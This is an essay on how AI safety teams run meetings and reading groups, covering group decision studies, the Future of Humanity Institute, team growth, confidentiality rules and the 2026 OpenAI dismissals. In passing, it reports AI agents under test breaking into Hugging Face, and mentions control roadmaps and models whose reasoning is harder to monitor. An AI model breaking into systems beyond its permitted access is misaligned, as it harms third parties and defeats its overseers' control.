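Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if they exchanged all their information, because people give too much weight to evidence for what they already believe. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the best answer when they exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first. A facilitator can put facts first by asking what people have observed before asking what they would do. In another study, appointing someone to argue against the emerging view improved decisions, but members reported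 more personal friction.

Software may be able to do some of the facilitator's work. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave an online hiring task to 138 groups of three people. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement, without being told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (33%), compared with 26 of 46 (57%) both when the model wrote to the whole group and when it wrote privately to each member.

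It's less clear why the model helped. When it sent messages to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it. When it messaged members privately, they revealed 1.9, too small an increase to rule out chance, yet these groups chose as well as those that received shared messages. More than 40% of the groups with a model still failed to choose the best candidate. Córdova and colleagues also didn't compare the model with a human facilitator, a role that someone on most safety teams could fill.

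Members of a safety team know different things. One may remember that a similar experiment failed last year, while another knows that the test data contain duplicates. A discussion can miss these facts while everyone talks about the graph on the screen. Reading groups are especially prone to this because everyone has read the same text. Their discussions are most useful when members bring something that isn't in the paper, as the "archaeologist" does in Raffel and Jacobson's course by finding related work.

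However, the eightfold figure is weak evidence of how often real teams go wrong. The experimenters designed the tasks so that the facts known to one person would overturn the group's first choice. In an ordinary meeting, such facts may well support what everyone already thinks, in which case the group loses nothing by missing them. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) also argue in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that incomplete sharing does not always harm a group's performance.

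Most of the groups also consisted of strangers or students with no stake in the answer. People who know one another may do better. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports a murder-mystery experiment in which groups that included people who knew each other were more likely than groups of strangers to identify the culprit when members had different clues. Strangers did better when everyone had all the clues. Groups may also miss less when they believe their problem has a provably correct answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this idea. If it holds, a team looking for a bug would miss less than one choosing next year's research, where nobody can prove which option was best.

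### Conversation, notes and joint projects

A team could try to get the same benefits in less time. The eight-person reading session described earlier takes 19 hours of staff time. If a researcher instead spends two hours writing a one-page note and seven colleagues each spend ten minutes reading it, the total is a little over three hours. People can read the note when it suits them, and somebody who joins next year can find it. Redwood's work on AI control grew out of an unplanned conversation, which also seems to support a less formal approach.

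There is some evidence that writing helps. Lightle and colleagues list information overload and selective memory among the reasons groups fail at hidden-profile tasks, and a written list of facts should help with both. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation Of Virtuality And Information Sharing In Teams*, which covers 94 studies, found that teams share more unique information when they communicate virtually, but are less open with one another in general. This is only indirect evidence for written notes, because virtual communication includes more than writing.

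In the laboratories he studied, Dunbar found that recordings of meetings gave a much better picture of how ideas had developed than notebooks, papers and interviews did. He asked a researcher who had found misplaced immune cells how the discovery came about, one week, one month, three months and nine months afterwards. The researcher never recalled the analogies that had come up at the meeting, or that the group had worked out the explanation together. If scientists forget this so quickly, a note written after a meeting will probably leave it out.

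This also makes recollections weaker evidence against meetings. Shlegeris and Greenblatt remembered Redwood's turning points as a chance conversation and a walk around an empty classroom. If colleagues had helped lead them there in ordinary meetings, they might easily have forgotten it years later.

Dunbar's evidence is good reason not to rely on a summary of conclusions, but it doesn't show that people reason worse in writing. A scientist's notebook is private, whereas Greenblatt's colleagues read his lab notes and answer them. A written exchange of objections could preserve the reasoning better than a meeting that nobody records.

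Informal conversation can miss useful knowledge, because people with a problem ask the colleagues they expect to know the answer, and the useful fact may belong to someone they wouldn't think to ask. A meeting puts the problem in front of everyone. It also helps members learn what their colleagues work on, which makes later conversations more useful. Nicholson and colleagues list making it clearer who knows what as one way to improve both a group's exchange of information and its final decision. Newcomers probably benefit most, since they don't yet know whom to ask and may be reluctant to interrupt.

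Working on the same project gives people a stronger reason to share what they know. Dunbar recommended overlapping projects and smaller groups working on similar problems, according to xcorr's *How real science labs work* (2014). But adding someone to a project takes far more effort than inviting them to a meeting about it, and Greenblatt concluded from Redwood's experience that projects with a few dedicated people usually finish sooner. People who have planned an experiment together may also stop questioning its assumptions, and an hour with a colleague from another project is an easy way to get those assumptions questioned.

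None of these studies compares a research team that meets regularly with one that relies on notes, conversation or joint projects. A sensible compromise would be to circulate results in writing and meet about those that surprised somebody or caused disagreement. Experienced researchers could probably skip most discussions of papers they don't plan to use.

If researchers call a meeting only when they notice something odd, some oddities will never be discussed. Dunbar found that scientists tended to ignore a surprise when it came early in a project and contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working. In a safety team, a researcher might dismiss a strange output as a bug. When meetings are regular, people sometimes have to present results they consider routine, and a colleague may notice that they aren't.

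## What changes when a team grows past a few dozen people?

A single weekly meeting gives each member of a large team few chances to present or speak. Suppose a team meets for an hour a week, 48 weeks a year, and each meeting has one talk and 40 minutes of discussion. In a team of 12, each member presents four times a year and would get 3 minutes and 20 seconds of each discussion if everyone spoke equally. In a team of 60, each member presents once every 15 months and would get 40 seconds.

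A team of 60 could split into five groups of 12 so that each member presents as often as in a team of 12, but each member would then hear only a fifth of the talks.

| | 12 people together | 60 people together | 60 people in five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks each member gives per year | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Equal share of a discussion | 3 min 20 s | 40 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Talks the team holds per year | 48 | 48 | 240 |
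| Talks each member hears per year | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Everyone still spends one hour a week in a meeting, so splitting adds only the time it takes to prepare four more talks.

Whole-team meetings have an advantage missing from the table: everyone who might correct the speaker is there. Suppose that for every talk, one colleague knows a fact that would change the speaker's mind. If all 60 people attend, the right colleague is present at all 48 talks a year. If the team splits at random into five groups of 12, that colleague is in the speaker's group only about 19% of the time. But the five groups hold 240 talks a year in total, so the right colleague is still present at about 45 of them.

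The two arrangements are therefore nearly equal on this count if people are as willing to speak in front of 59 colleagues as in front of 11. They probably aren't, which favours the small groups. But the whole team should hear a talk about a very expensive planned experiment, because four other talks can't make up for an objection missed in that one.

### Discussions among five and among ten people

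In discussions among ten or more people, the four or five most talkative produce most of the speech, according to earlier studies cited in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (Fay, Garrod and Carletta, 2000). If five people took half of a 40-minute discussion among 60, the other 55 would have about 22 seconds each.

Fay and colleagues tested whether the size of a group affects who influences whom. They asked 150 undergraduates to imagine that they were on a university committee dealing with plagiarism. Each student read a page about a journalism student who had copied another writer's work, then ranked 13 issues by importance, such as the extent of the copying and the reasons for it. The students discussed the case around a table for about 20 minutes, in ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Then each student ranked the issues again alone, this time according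 to what their group had said and agreed.

The experimenters then compared the members' second rankings, allowing for how much people had agreed beforehand. In the groups of five, members agreed most with those they had exchanged turns with, and the most talkative person had no special influence. In the groups of ten, members agreed more with the most talkative person than with the fifth most talkative, and it made no difference whom they had exchanged turns with.

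People interrupted 31% of turns in the groups of five and 25% in the groups of ten, even though the larger groups had twice as many people. They spoke about 17 words at a time in the groups of five and 22 in the groups of ten. The smaller groups also had more exchanges in which one person spoke, another replied and the first answered.

In a second experiment, 100 other people each listened to recordings of one five-person discussion and one ten-person discussion. They agreed more about which issues had mattered after hearing the ten-person discussion. Their rankings of the issues were also closer to the dominant speaker's than to the fifth most talkative person's, but only for the ten-person discussions. Fay and colleagues concluded that speakers in a large group make themselves clear to everyone, while speakers in a small group talk mainly to the person they are answering.

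That explanation is doubtful, and one of its authors later helped test it. In *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, Rogers, Fay and Maybery (2013) asked 100 students to describe abstract shapes in writing so that either they or one, four or nine other people could recognise them. The students wrote more for other people than for themselves, but no more for nine people than for one. When 250 other students did a similar task by text chat, in groups of two, three or five, the larger groups typed more before everyone had found the right shape. This suggests that outsiders can follow large-group discussions more easily because more people ask questions and offer their own descriptions, rather than because speakers plan for a bigger audience.

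Much of the extra effort disappeared with practice. By the fourth round, people describing shapes to four listeners needed about as many words as people describing them to one. A team that splits into groups might therefore benefit from keeping the same members together for a while, though remembering what to call a shape is much easier than learning a colleague's research.

The 2000 experiment is only modest evidence about research meetings. The students had no special knowledge of the case, no chair and only 20 minutes, and the experimenters measured influence without testing whether it led to better recommendations. A group may be right to follow the person who talks most if that person also knows most, and in a seminar the speaker is supposed to talk most. The experiment also compared only two group sizes, so it gives no figure for 20 people, let alone 60.

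But ten people is a small team, so if the result does carry over, discussion starts to change long before a team reaches a few dozen. Even the groups of 12 in the table would be too big for everyone to argue with everyone else, and would still need to break into fours for part of the hour, as MIRI recommends. Fay and colleagues advise using small groups to consider a range of opinions and large ones to spread a particular opinion, such as a leader's.

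### The Future of Humanity Institute

The fullest account of research meetings in a growing group comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety became one of its main subjects before it closed in April 2024. Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete, and that other members would emphasize different things.

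In its first years, the institute had a director and three salaried researchers. In 2009, Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, but its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. An internal study group on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) discussed the drafts as he wrote, and these discussions also led to separate research papers. He also got outside comments by circulating an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011.

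Few other study groups in the field are known to have worked on an unfinished text that later became influential. We know less about how much the group improved the book, because Sandberg doesn't record how often it met, who led it or which arguments Bostrom changed as a result. Bostrom might have written much the same book alone.

The book's success brought in much more money. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. Sandberg remembers desks squeezed into every possible space and research meetings that were "standing room only". He often didn't reach his office in the morning because someone drew him into a conversation on the way. Staff also shared unfinished ideas on whiteboards, and Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a central room surrounded by them became known as the "whiteboard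 panopticon".

A packed room is good evidence that people wanted to come, but weaker evidence of how good the discussion was. The rooms were also part of the problem, since visitors were nearly always working in the main ones. Smaller meetings continued as the institute grew. The final report includes a photograph of a reading group in 2017 and a photograph from January 2018 whose caption names six people discussing AI safety.

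Staff could set up their own, very independent subgroups. One worked on biological risks and another on the ethics of population size. A third, on AI governance, started in 2017 and became the largest team in the institute. In 2021 it left the university to escape the Philosophy Faculty's restrictions and became GovAI.

The institute held very few planning or organisational meetings. Most of its meetings were only for discussing ideas or presenting research, often informally. Sandberg lists this among the things that made the institute what it was, but he also writes that paying so little attention to structure sometimes backfired. He thinks an informal structure can't last beyond a certain size, and that an organisation has to replace it gradually without becoming rigid or leaving everything to the director. He calls this tricky and admits that "in my opinion we somewhat failed".

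Ough gives an example. In August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from running the institute's two-year programme for young researchers. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with the staff, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". The letter eventually reached the Philosophy Faculty, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

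A group can hold lively, well-attended research meetings and still communicate badly. People don't learn from a discussion of superintelligence who decides on new hires or who is dealing with the university. Four people can find this out over lunch, but in a group of 40 somebody has to tell them. At the institute, Bostrom knew the most and preferred not to be disturbed. Tanya Singh, who spent five years there and was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times.

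Turnover probably added to the need. The institute hired people on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to only about 30% of them. Short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but they also meant that many of the people at any meeting were fairly new and would soon leave, taking their knowledge of past arguments with them. The institute started Cotton-Barratt's programme in 2018 because job applicants were often too narrow and uninterested in linking their work with other people's, a problem that meetings alone had evidently not solved.

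The institute's closure is weak evidence that it outgrew its meetings. The Philosophy Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames the university's bureaucracy, though he also says the institute put too little effort into its relations with the faculty. Ough quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member, who wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

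It is also impossible to say at what size the informal approach stopped working, because the pandemic sent everyone home in early 2020, soon after the institute reached its peak. By the time staff could gather again, they had a new building, and hiring had stopped. The new lunch room was meant to get people from several organisations talking, but Sandberg writes that the staff missed the big whiteboards.

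### How fast have safety teams grown?

Google DeepMind's team has published the clearest growth figures of any large safety team. It grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, nearly doubling in about 20 months. A team member said at the time that its size could defensibly be put anywhere between 30 and 50, depending on who counted as part of it, and that the growth rates came from one arbitrary way of deciding. These figures imply a team of roughly 16 to 26 at the end of 2022, which fits another member's count of 20 to 25 that year.

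If nobody had left, about 47% of the team in August 2024 would have joined in the previous 20 months, and any departures would make the share higher. Nearly half the team had therefore missed the discussions in which longer-serving members settled questions before 2023.

In Google DeepMind's hiring post of February 2025, Rohin Shah warned that if a team grows by more than 25% in a short enough time, the latest recruit can do more harm than good. For increases of up to 25%, he expected adding people to his team to be about ten times as valuable as adding the same percentage of computing power.

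The warning is more credible because it comes from someone who was trying to hire. But he gave no reason for choosing 25% and didn't say how short the time would have to be. His own team had exceeded that rate twice in a row, and he didn't suggest that it had suffered.

One likely reason for such a limit is the time experienced members spend on new ones. Suppose each recruit needs four hours a week of colleagues' time for the first few months. If a team of 40 takes on ten people, each existing member gives up one hour a week. If it takes on 40, each gives up four hours, and the recruits get most of their explanations from people who are short of time. Redwood's former chief executive also came to think that fast growth had strained its managers.

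No 2026 headcount is publicly known for the safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the AI Security Institute. Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 description of two years of their team's work doesn't give the team's size, and neither does the hiring post they published with it. Zico Kolter's figure for OpenAI includes many people who don't do research. By the 2025 estimates, the other three teams were at or near the Future of Humanity Institute's peak size, though Shah thought early that year that Anthropic's team was probably "substantially larger" than his own.

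The teams have probably grown since then, but at different speeds. In his summary of his interview with Shah in December 2025, Wiblin said that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. By July 2026, Farquhar and Shah were recruiting in every area of the team's work.

As Shah's team has grown, its work has changed. He told Wiblin that the team increasingly needed people who would take an obvious safety measure and get it working in the product, which calls for more software engineering and less invention. These new members might learn much more from hearing why a filter took four months to install than from a talk about a clever theoretical result. Many of the people who have to act on the team's findings work elsewhere in Google and would not normally come to its seminars.

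The team has also divided its work further since 2022, when it had two parts. In 2025, Google DeepMind set up a subteam to make models safer in everyday use by studying what happens inside them. Google DeepMind's July 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, mentions specialised subteams, and that month's summary of recent work covers seven areas of research.

None of this shows how the team's meetings changed. A team with seven research areas could hold seven weekly discussions, one big one or none, and the same people can keep meeting every week after a manager formally reorganises the team.

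### How can a large team keep its meetings useful?

The obvious response is to split into subgroups, either by subject or with a mix of subjects in each. Subject groups can give more expert advice because their members are the most likely to remember a relevant earlier experiment, as Dunbar's biologists often did. But those members also tend to share assumptions. A mixed group is more likely to question those assumptions, though its members need more background before they can say anything useful. A team could use subject groups to discuss unfinished experiments and mixed groups to read papers, where everybody starts from the same text.

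Either way, members stop hearing about most of their colleagues' work. Two groups can run nearly the same experiment without knowing it, or use the same word for different things. An easy remedy is to send the whole team one line about each of next week's talks, including the question the speaker most wants answered, so that a colleague in another group who knows the answer can attend. In the random split described earlier, that colleague would otherwise miss about four talks out of five.

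The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has a reading group called *Robots in Disguise* that grew beyond the team that started it. It began among the institute's research engineers as a group on Transformers, the design behind most language models. By March 2025 it covered fundamental AI research in general and met every Monday from 11 to 12, open to everyone. Members proposed topics on a shared page and showed their preferences with emoji. Three named organisers ran the group, and its old slides and readings were in a public archive.

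When the Alan Turing Institute's group opened its meetings to other teams, it also widened its subject. That makes sense, since people from other teams would have less reason to come every week to hear about a single kind of model. But the engineers who wanted to study Transformers in depth now had to share the hour with other topics. The Institute doesn't state on the group's page why or when it opened the meetings, or how many people came.

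The Alan Turing Institute also has a reading group on a narrower subject. Its *Neuro-AI reading group* meets every other Friday to discuss neuroscience and AI. None of the three organisers also organises the Monday group, but two of them, Levan Bokeria and Jess Yu, have contributed to the Monday group's archive. People who belong to both groups can pass news between them without any formal arrangement, though they have to find time for both. Neither group belongs to a safety team, and both are more open than a company could allow for discussions of unreleased models.

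A large team can also bring everyone together for a few selected talks. Suppose the five groups of 12 meet separately for three weeks out of four, and in the fourth week the whole team hears a repeat of the best recent talk. Each member still presents to a small group three times a year. The team holds 180 different talks a year, and each member hears about 46 of them, or a quarter. Without joint meetings they would hear a fifth, so the monthly talk helps only if someone selects it well.

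The selection also makes this format risky. Whoever chooses will be tempted to pick finished work that went well, because people dislike showing 60 colleagues a failed experiment. Yet the other groups may most need to hear about the failures, so that they don't repeat them. A team could reserve every third joint meeting for something that didn't work. It should do the main criticism beforehand, in the small group, and use the large meeting for results and decisions that everyone needs to know. Dario Amodei uses his fortnightly address at Anthropic this way for the whole company, though the speaker there doesn't have to be selected.

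Recordings let people hear talks they missed and save experienced members from giving the same introduction to each new colleague. Farquhar and Shah point applicants to a course in which the team explains parts of its approach in five-minute talks, and talks that short would suit a new employee's first week. But someone watching a recording can't ask the speaker what a term means or raise an objection.

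Recorded talks are easier to follow than recorded discussions. In the plagiarism experiment, people who listened to five-person discussions agreed less about what had mattered than people who listened to ten-person ones. A small group that has argued well may therefore leave a recording that colleagues find hard to follow. It would be better to record only the talk, as Yan's paper club does, and write down the main objection from the discussion and the answer to it.

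A written digest is quicker to use than a recording, but reading it still takes time. If each of five groups in a 60-person team writes a page a week, and every member spends ten minutes on each of the other four groups' pages, the team spends 40 hours a week reading, compared with 60 in the meetings themselves. A single page for all five groups cuts the reading to ten hours but leaves each group about a hundred words, which is enough to say what somebody found and whom to ask about it, but not to explain the reasoning. A reader who sees only the conclusion may trust a result that the group itself thought shaky.

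Longer documents can give the groups a common plan. Google DeepMind's team has published one roadmap for technical safety and another for controlling AI systems that might be working against their users. Shah and Farquhar say these have been very useful for organising work inside the team. People in one group can learn from a roadmap why another group's project exists, which a weekly digest seldom has room to explain. But a long plan can't keep up with new results, and the team has already added new areas, such as one that works with the developers of the Gemini models to find and fix sources of misbehaviour.

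All of this takes time to arrange, and in a small team a volunteer usually does it. The Monday group in London shows how much can depend on one or two people. By the last count, 25 people had contributed to its online archive, but two of its organisers, Ryan Chan and Federico Nanni, had made 267 of the 328 recorded changes (81%). They also led the February 2025 discussion of the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to an earlier version of the Alan Turing Institute's page. The changes don't show who attended or spoke, but the group would have needed new help quickly if those two had left.

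A team of 60 can afford to pay someone to organize its seminars and reading groups. If each of five groups needs two hours a week for finding a speaker, booking a room and sending out the notes, that is ten hours a week, or about a quarter of a full-time job. GovAI planned to give this work to a research manager when it had only about 15 people. Paying an organizer frees researchers' time and keeps the series going when a keen volunteer leaves.

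A paid organiser can keep a meeting going after it has stopped being useful, because cancelling it would remove part of their job. Members may also leave the choice of topics to the organiser, who then needs to know enough about the research to judge which results the whole team should hear. At the Future of Humanity Institute, most of the really successful operations staff joined in the discussions and helped write papers. Sandberg advises hiring curious people.

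## Who may attend, and what can be said in the room?

At a closed meeting, members can discuss unreleased models and unpublished results. An open meeting brings in people who don't share the team's assumptions and lets small groups share speakers, as the organisations around FAR.AI's Berkeley seminar do. It's hard to get both benefits in one meeting, because a careful speaker will say only what everyone present is allowed to hear.

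A person excluded from a seminar could be a visitor from another organisation, or a colleague from the next desk who has no clearance for the project. Excluding visitors affects a discussion very differently from excluding colleagues.

### MIRI's closed rooms

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them. It feared that a better understanding of AI safety might also help people build more powerful AI, and it could not tell in advance which ideas would. MIRI (2018) explained that many of its researchers were holding back from ideas they had not yet checked for this danger. MIRI had also tried retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a slow process and everyone's support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely there.

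The most direct evidence of how confidentiality affects conversation in a safety group comes from MIRI, whose researchers felt that they brainstormed more freely and had more ideas in a closed room. MIRI does not mention seminars, but this kind of brainstorming is close to a work-in-progress meeting. MIRI reported these impressions while defending its decision to keep work confidential, and they don't show that the extra ideas were any good. Some of the freedom may have had little to do with dangerous ideas. MIRI noticed how much effort people spend imagining how their work will look to others, and a team could relieve that worry just by promising not to repeat half-formed remarks.

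Under the policy, researchers no longer had to decide whether an idea was safe to share before discussing it with colleagues, only before making it public. MIRI expected to get less useful feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. It also expected more trouble recruiting, since it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with potential hires. It described these drawbacks as substantial but predicted that its research would go faster overall.

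MIRI also kept open the option of sharing some findings only with other closed safety groups. Anthropic did something similar in 2021 when it showed unpublished work to Redwood. A team can get outside criticism this way without publishing, but only from people it already trusts, who may well share its assumptions.

The policy had exceptions. One researcher who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI announced that their own work would stay public by default. Anyone in that position has to remember which ideas came from closed discussions, and may find it easier to avoid some conversations.

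### Clearance at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the restrictions have also applied between colleagues. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that employees could access only the projects they had specific clearance for, a practice called "information tenting". According to The Decoder's summary of the story, only colleagues with access could discuss the o1 model with its developers. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the rule covered conversations in communal office spaces, and that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

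These three articles should not count as independent evidence, because they cover the same changes, for which the Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to the company, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch OpenAI's coding product Codex, gave a first-hand account of information split between separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI therefore almost certainly did compartmentalize information, but there is weaker evidence that this slowed people down.

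The accounts concern office conversations and chat channels, so any effect on seminars is an inference. It is fairly safe, because restricting who may discuss a project in a shared office would be pointless if people could discuss it freely in a seminar. Either the organiser has to check the audience against a list, or the speaker has to leave out the restricted material.

Suppose ten members of a 40-person safety team have clearance for a new model, and one of them gives a talk about it to the other nine. If one colleague knows a fact that would change the speaker's mind, and is equally likely to be any of the other 39, the chance that they are in the room is 9 in 39, or about 23%. The real chance is probably higher, because the people with clearance tend to know most about the model, but they may not include a colleague who remembers the same failure in an older model. When a team splits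 into groups for convenience, that colleague can see the talk on next week's list and attend, but when a project is restricted, even the title may be secret.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had slowed the release of its research, with a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that it considered strategic. The report was about publication rather than seminars, but the embargo could affect seminars too. It could make internal talks more valuable, because nobody outside the company can point out mistakes in a paper during those six months. It could also leave the company's researchers with less new work to discuss at other groups' seminars.

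### What changed in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), several former employees were not surprised. Since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, staff had been warning top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had begun to change its approach.

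This seems to conflict with the reports of a lockdown in 2025, but a company can make it harder for colleagues to talk to each other and still fail to keep out a spy. The device was in an executive room, not a researchers' meeting. If OpenAI responds by tightening the rules for every meeting room, its safety researchers will presumably have to follow them too, though nobody has reported such rules.

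Independent evaluators might also be able to attend. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them ongoing access like that of employees. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as following Anthropic in giving evaluators more access. The promise does not mention seminars, but an evaluator with this access could plausibly sit in on a work-in-progress meeting and criticise results that ordinary visitors are not allowed to see. However, staff might say less in front of someone whose job is to assess the company.

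### The October 2026 dismissals

Confidentiality rules limit what people may say. Fear of the consequences may also keep members from voicing disagreements that they are free to voice. That fear became a public issue at OpenAI when the company dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. The public dispute is about how they handled information, and neither side has connected it with a seminar or reading group.

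In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR to investigate. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, that Balesni also worked on the investigation, and that Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

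OpenAI said it had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the details of any violation.

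The three gave different accounts of what they had heard from the company:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets. He denied sharing any.
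- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it they denied being the source of a press leak about new models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They also wrote that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood.

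They feared most for the people who remained. They wrote that until the previous week staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", but their former colleagues were now afraid to. If behaviour that was normal a month earlier could get someone dismissed, everybody would be "left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The company said it agreed with their recommendations.

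The public evidence does not show who is right about the dismissals, because OpenAI has given no details that anyone could check and the three are defending their own reputations. Colleagues who believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will be more careful around outsiders, even if they are mistaken. The three no longer worked at the company when they described the mood there, so their letter is better evidence of what they feared than of how many people had stopped speaking openly.

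The letter suggests that vague rules do more harm than strict ones. If so, they probably do more harm in internal meetings too, though this is an inference. A researcher who knows that the design of an unreleased model is off limits can talk freely about everything else, but one who doesn't know what counts as mishandling information may decide not to ask a question, especially with an evaluator in the room.

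Earlier complaints about openness at OpenAI were mostly about what people could publish. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish work on the risks of advanced AI. In October, Miles Brundage left after more than six years, saying that the company had increasingly restricted what he could write in published research, according to Fortune (2024). Staff may still have argued freely in the office during this period, as the 2026 letter suggests.

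In June 2024, an open letter asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the signers were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that about half stayed anonymous. Some of them evidently felt unsafe criticising their employer in public, but they may have been outspoken in a meeting of eight people.

### Does a closed team converge on its leaders' views?

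Some people worry that a team which reads and debates mainly with itself will come to believe whatever its leaders believe. This can happen without intimidation. Suppose a new member thinks some outcome has a 20% chance and the leader thinks 60%. If the member closes 5% of the remaining gap at each weekly meeting, they will be at about 57% after 48 meetings, without having heard a decisive argument.

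The calculation assumes that the leader never changes their view. If all 12 members of a group influenced one another equally, they would settle at the average of their starting views, and the leader's view would be only a twelfth of that average. So the argument depends on leaders having much more influence than other members. They often do, judging by Rohin Shah's guess about his own influence at Google DeepMind and by the ten-person groups in the plagiarism experiment.

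MIRI described something like convergence when it told applicants that many people who come to agree with it first find its outlook weird, silly or wrong, then change their minds after months or years of its worldview "slowly rubbing off on them". MIRI recognised that this could happen either because the worldview was right or because people had fallen for "false-but-compelling ideas". An outsider can't tell which from agreement alone. Groups can also become uniform without persuading anyone, if people who disagree don't apply or soon leave.

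Yet in the same document, MIRI reported "significant uncertainty and disagreement" among its own staff about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Members of DeepMind's alignment team also disagreed on many points in the 2022 survey. These are only two groups, but they suggest that closed teams don't end up agreeing about everything. It seems more likely that members come to share broad assumptions, such as which problem matters most, but still disagree about forecasts and methods. The shared assumptions are harder to notice than the disagreements because nobody in the meeting brings them up.

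A team with secret results can still read other people's papers. How much it considers views from outside depends partly on who chooses them. If a leader picks every paper, the reading group will add to that leader's influence. If members take turns, a sceptic gets to choose one every few weeks.

### Outside speakers, assigned critics and written opinions

Nobody appears to have tested whether outside speakers keep a team's opinions from converging. In the example above, if one meeting in four had a speaker who shared the newcomer's original view and was as persuasive as the leader, the newcomer would end the year at about 47% instead of 57%. That is a modest effect for twelve visits. Organisers often invite people they already admire, but a team that wants to be challenged should invite someone who thinks its main project is a mistake.

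Outsiders can notice things that a team misses. Neel Nanda told two Anthropic researchers about papers related to their work, but he could do so only because they had published a note on it. A visitor who hears a censored version of an experiment can question its purpose but not its data. Leaders can also ignore good advice, as Redwood's chief executive did when Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra warned him about growing too fast.

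An assigned critic can see the confidential results if the team gives that person clearance. The evidence for this remedy is somewhat better, since an appointed critic improved decisions in one of the experiments described earlier, despite some friction. The job gives a junior member an excuse to disagree with the manager, but colleagues may discount the objections because they know the critic has to object to something. Rotating the job should reduce the friction, and the team can ask the critic to find the single objection he or she actually believes. Anthropic's stress-testing team criticises reports as part of its permanent duties, which should make dissent safer still, but its members also work for the company's leaders.

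Writing opinions down before a discussion is the quickest remedy, taking about five minutes per meeting. The evidence for it is indirect. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups did better when they discussed facts before preferences, so a facilitator who starts by reading out everyone's verdict may make things worse. It would be better to collect the verdicts privately, discuss what people know, and then ask who has changed their mind.

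If the verdicts are about the leader's own project, members may want to give them anonymously, as in Victoria Krakovna's survey at DeepMind. Anonymity works for ratings, but in a team of eight, colleagues will often recognise who wrote a comment from its style or from a complaint that person often makes.
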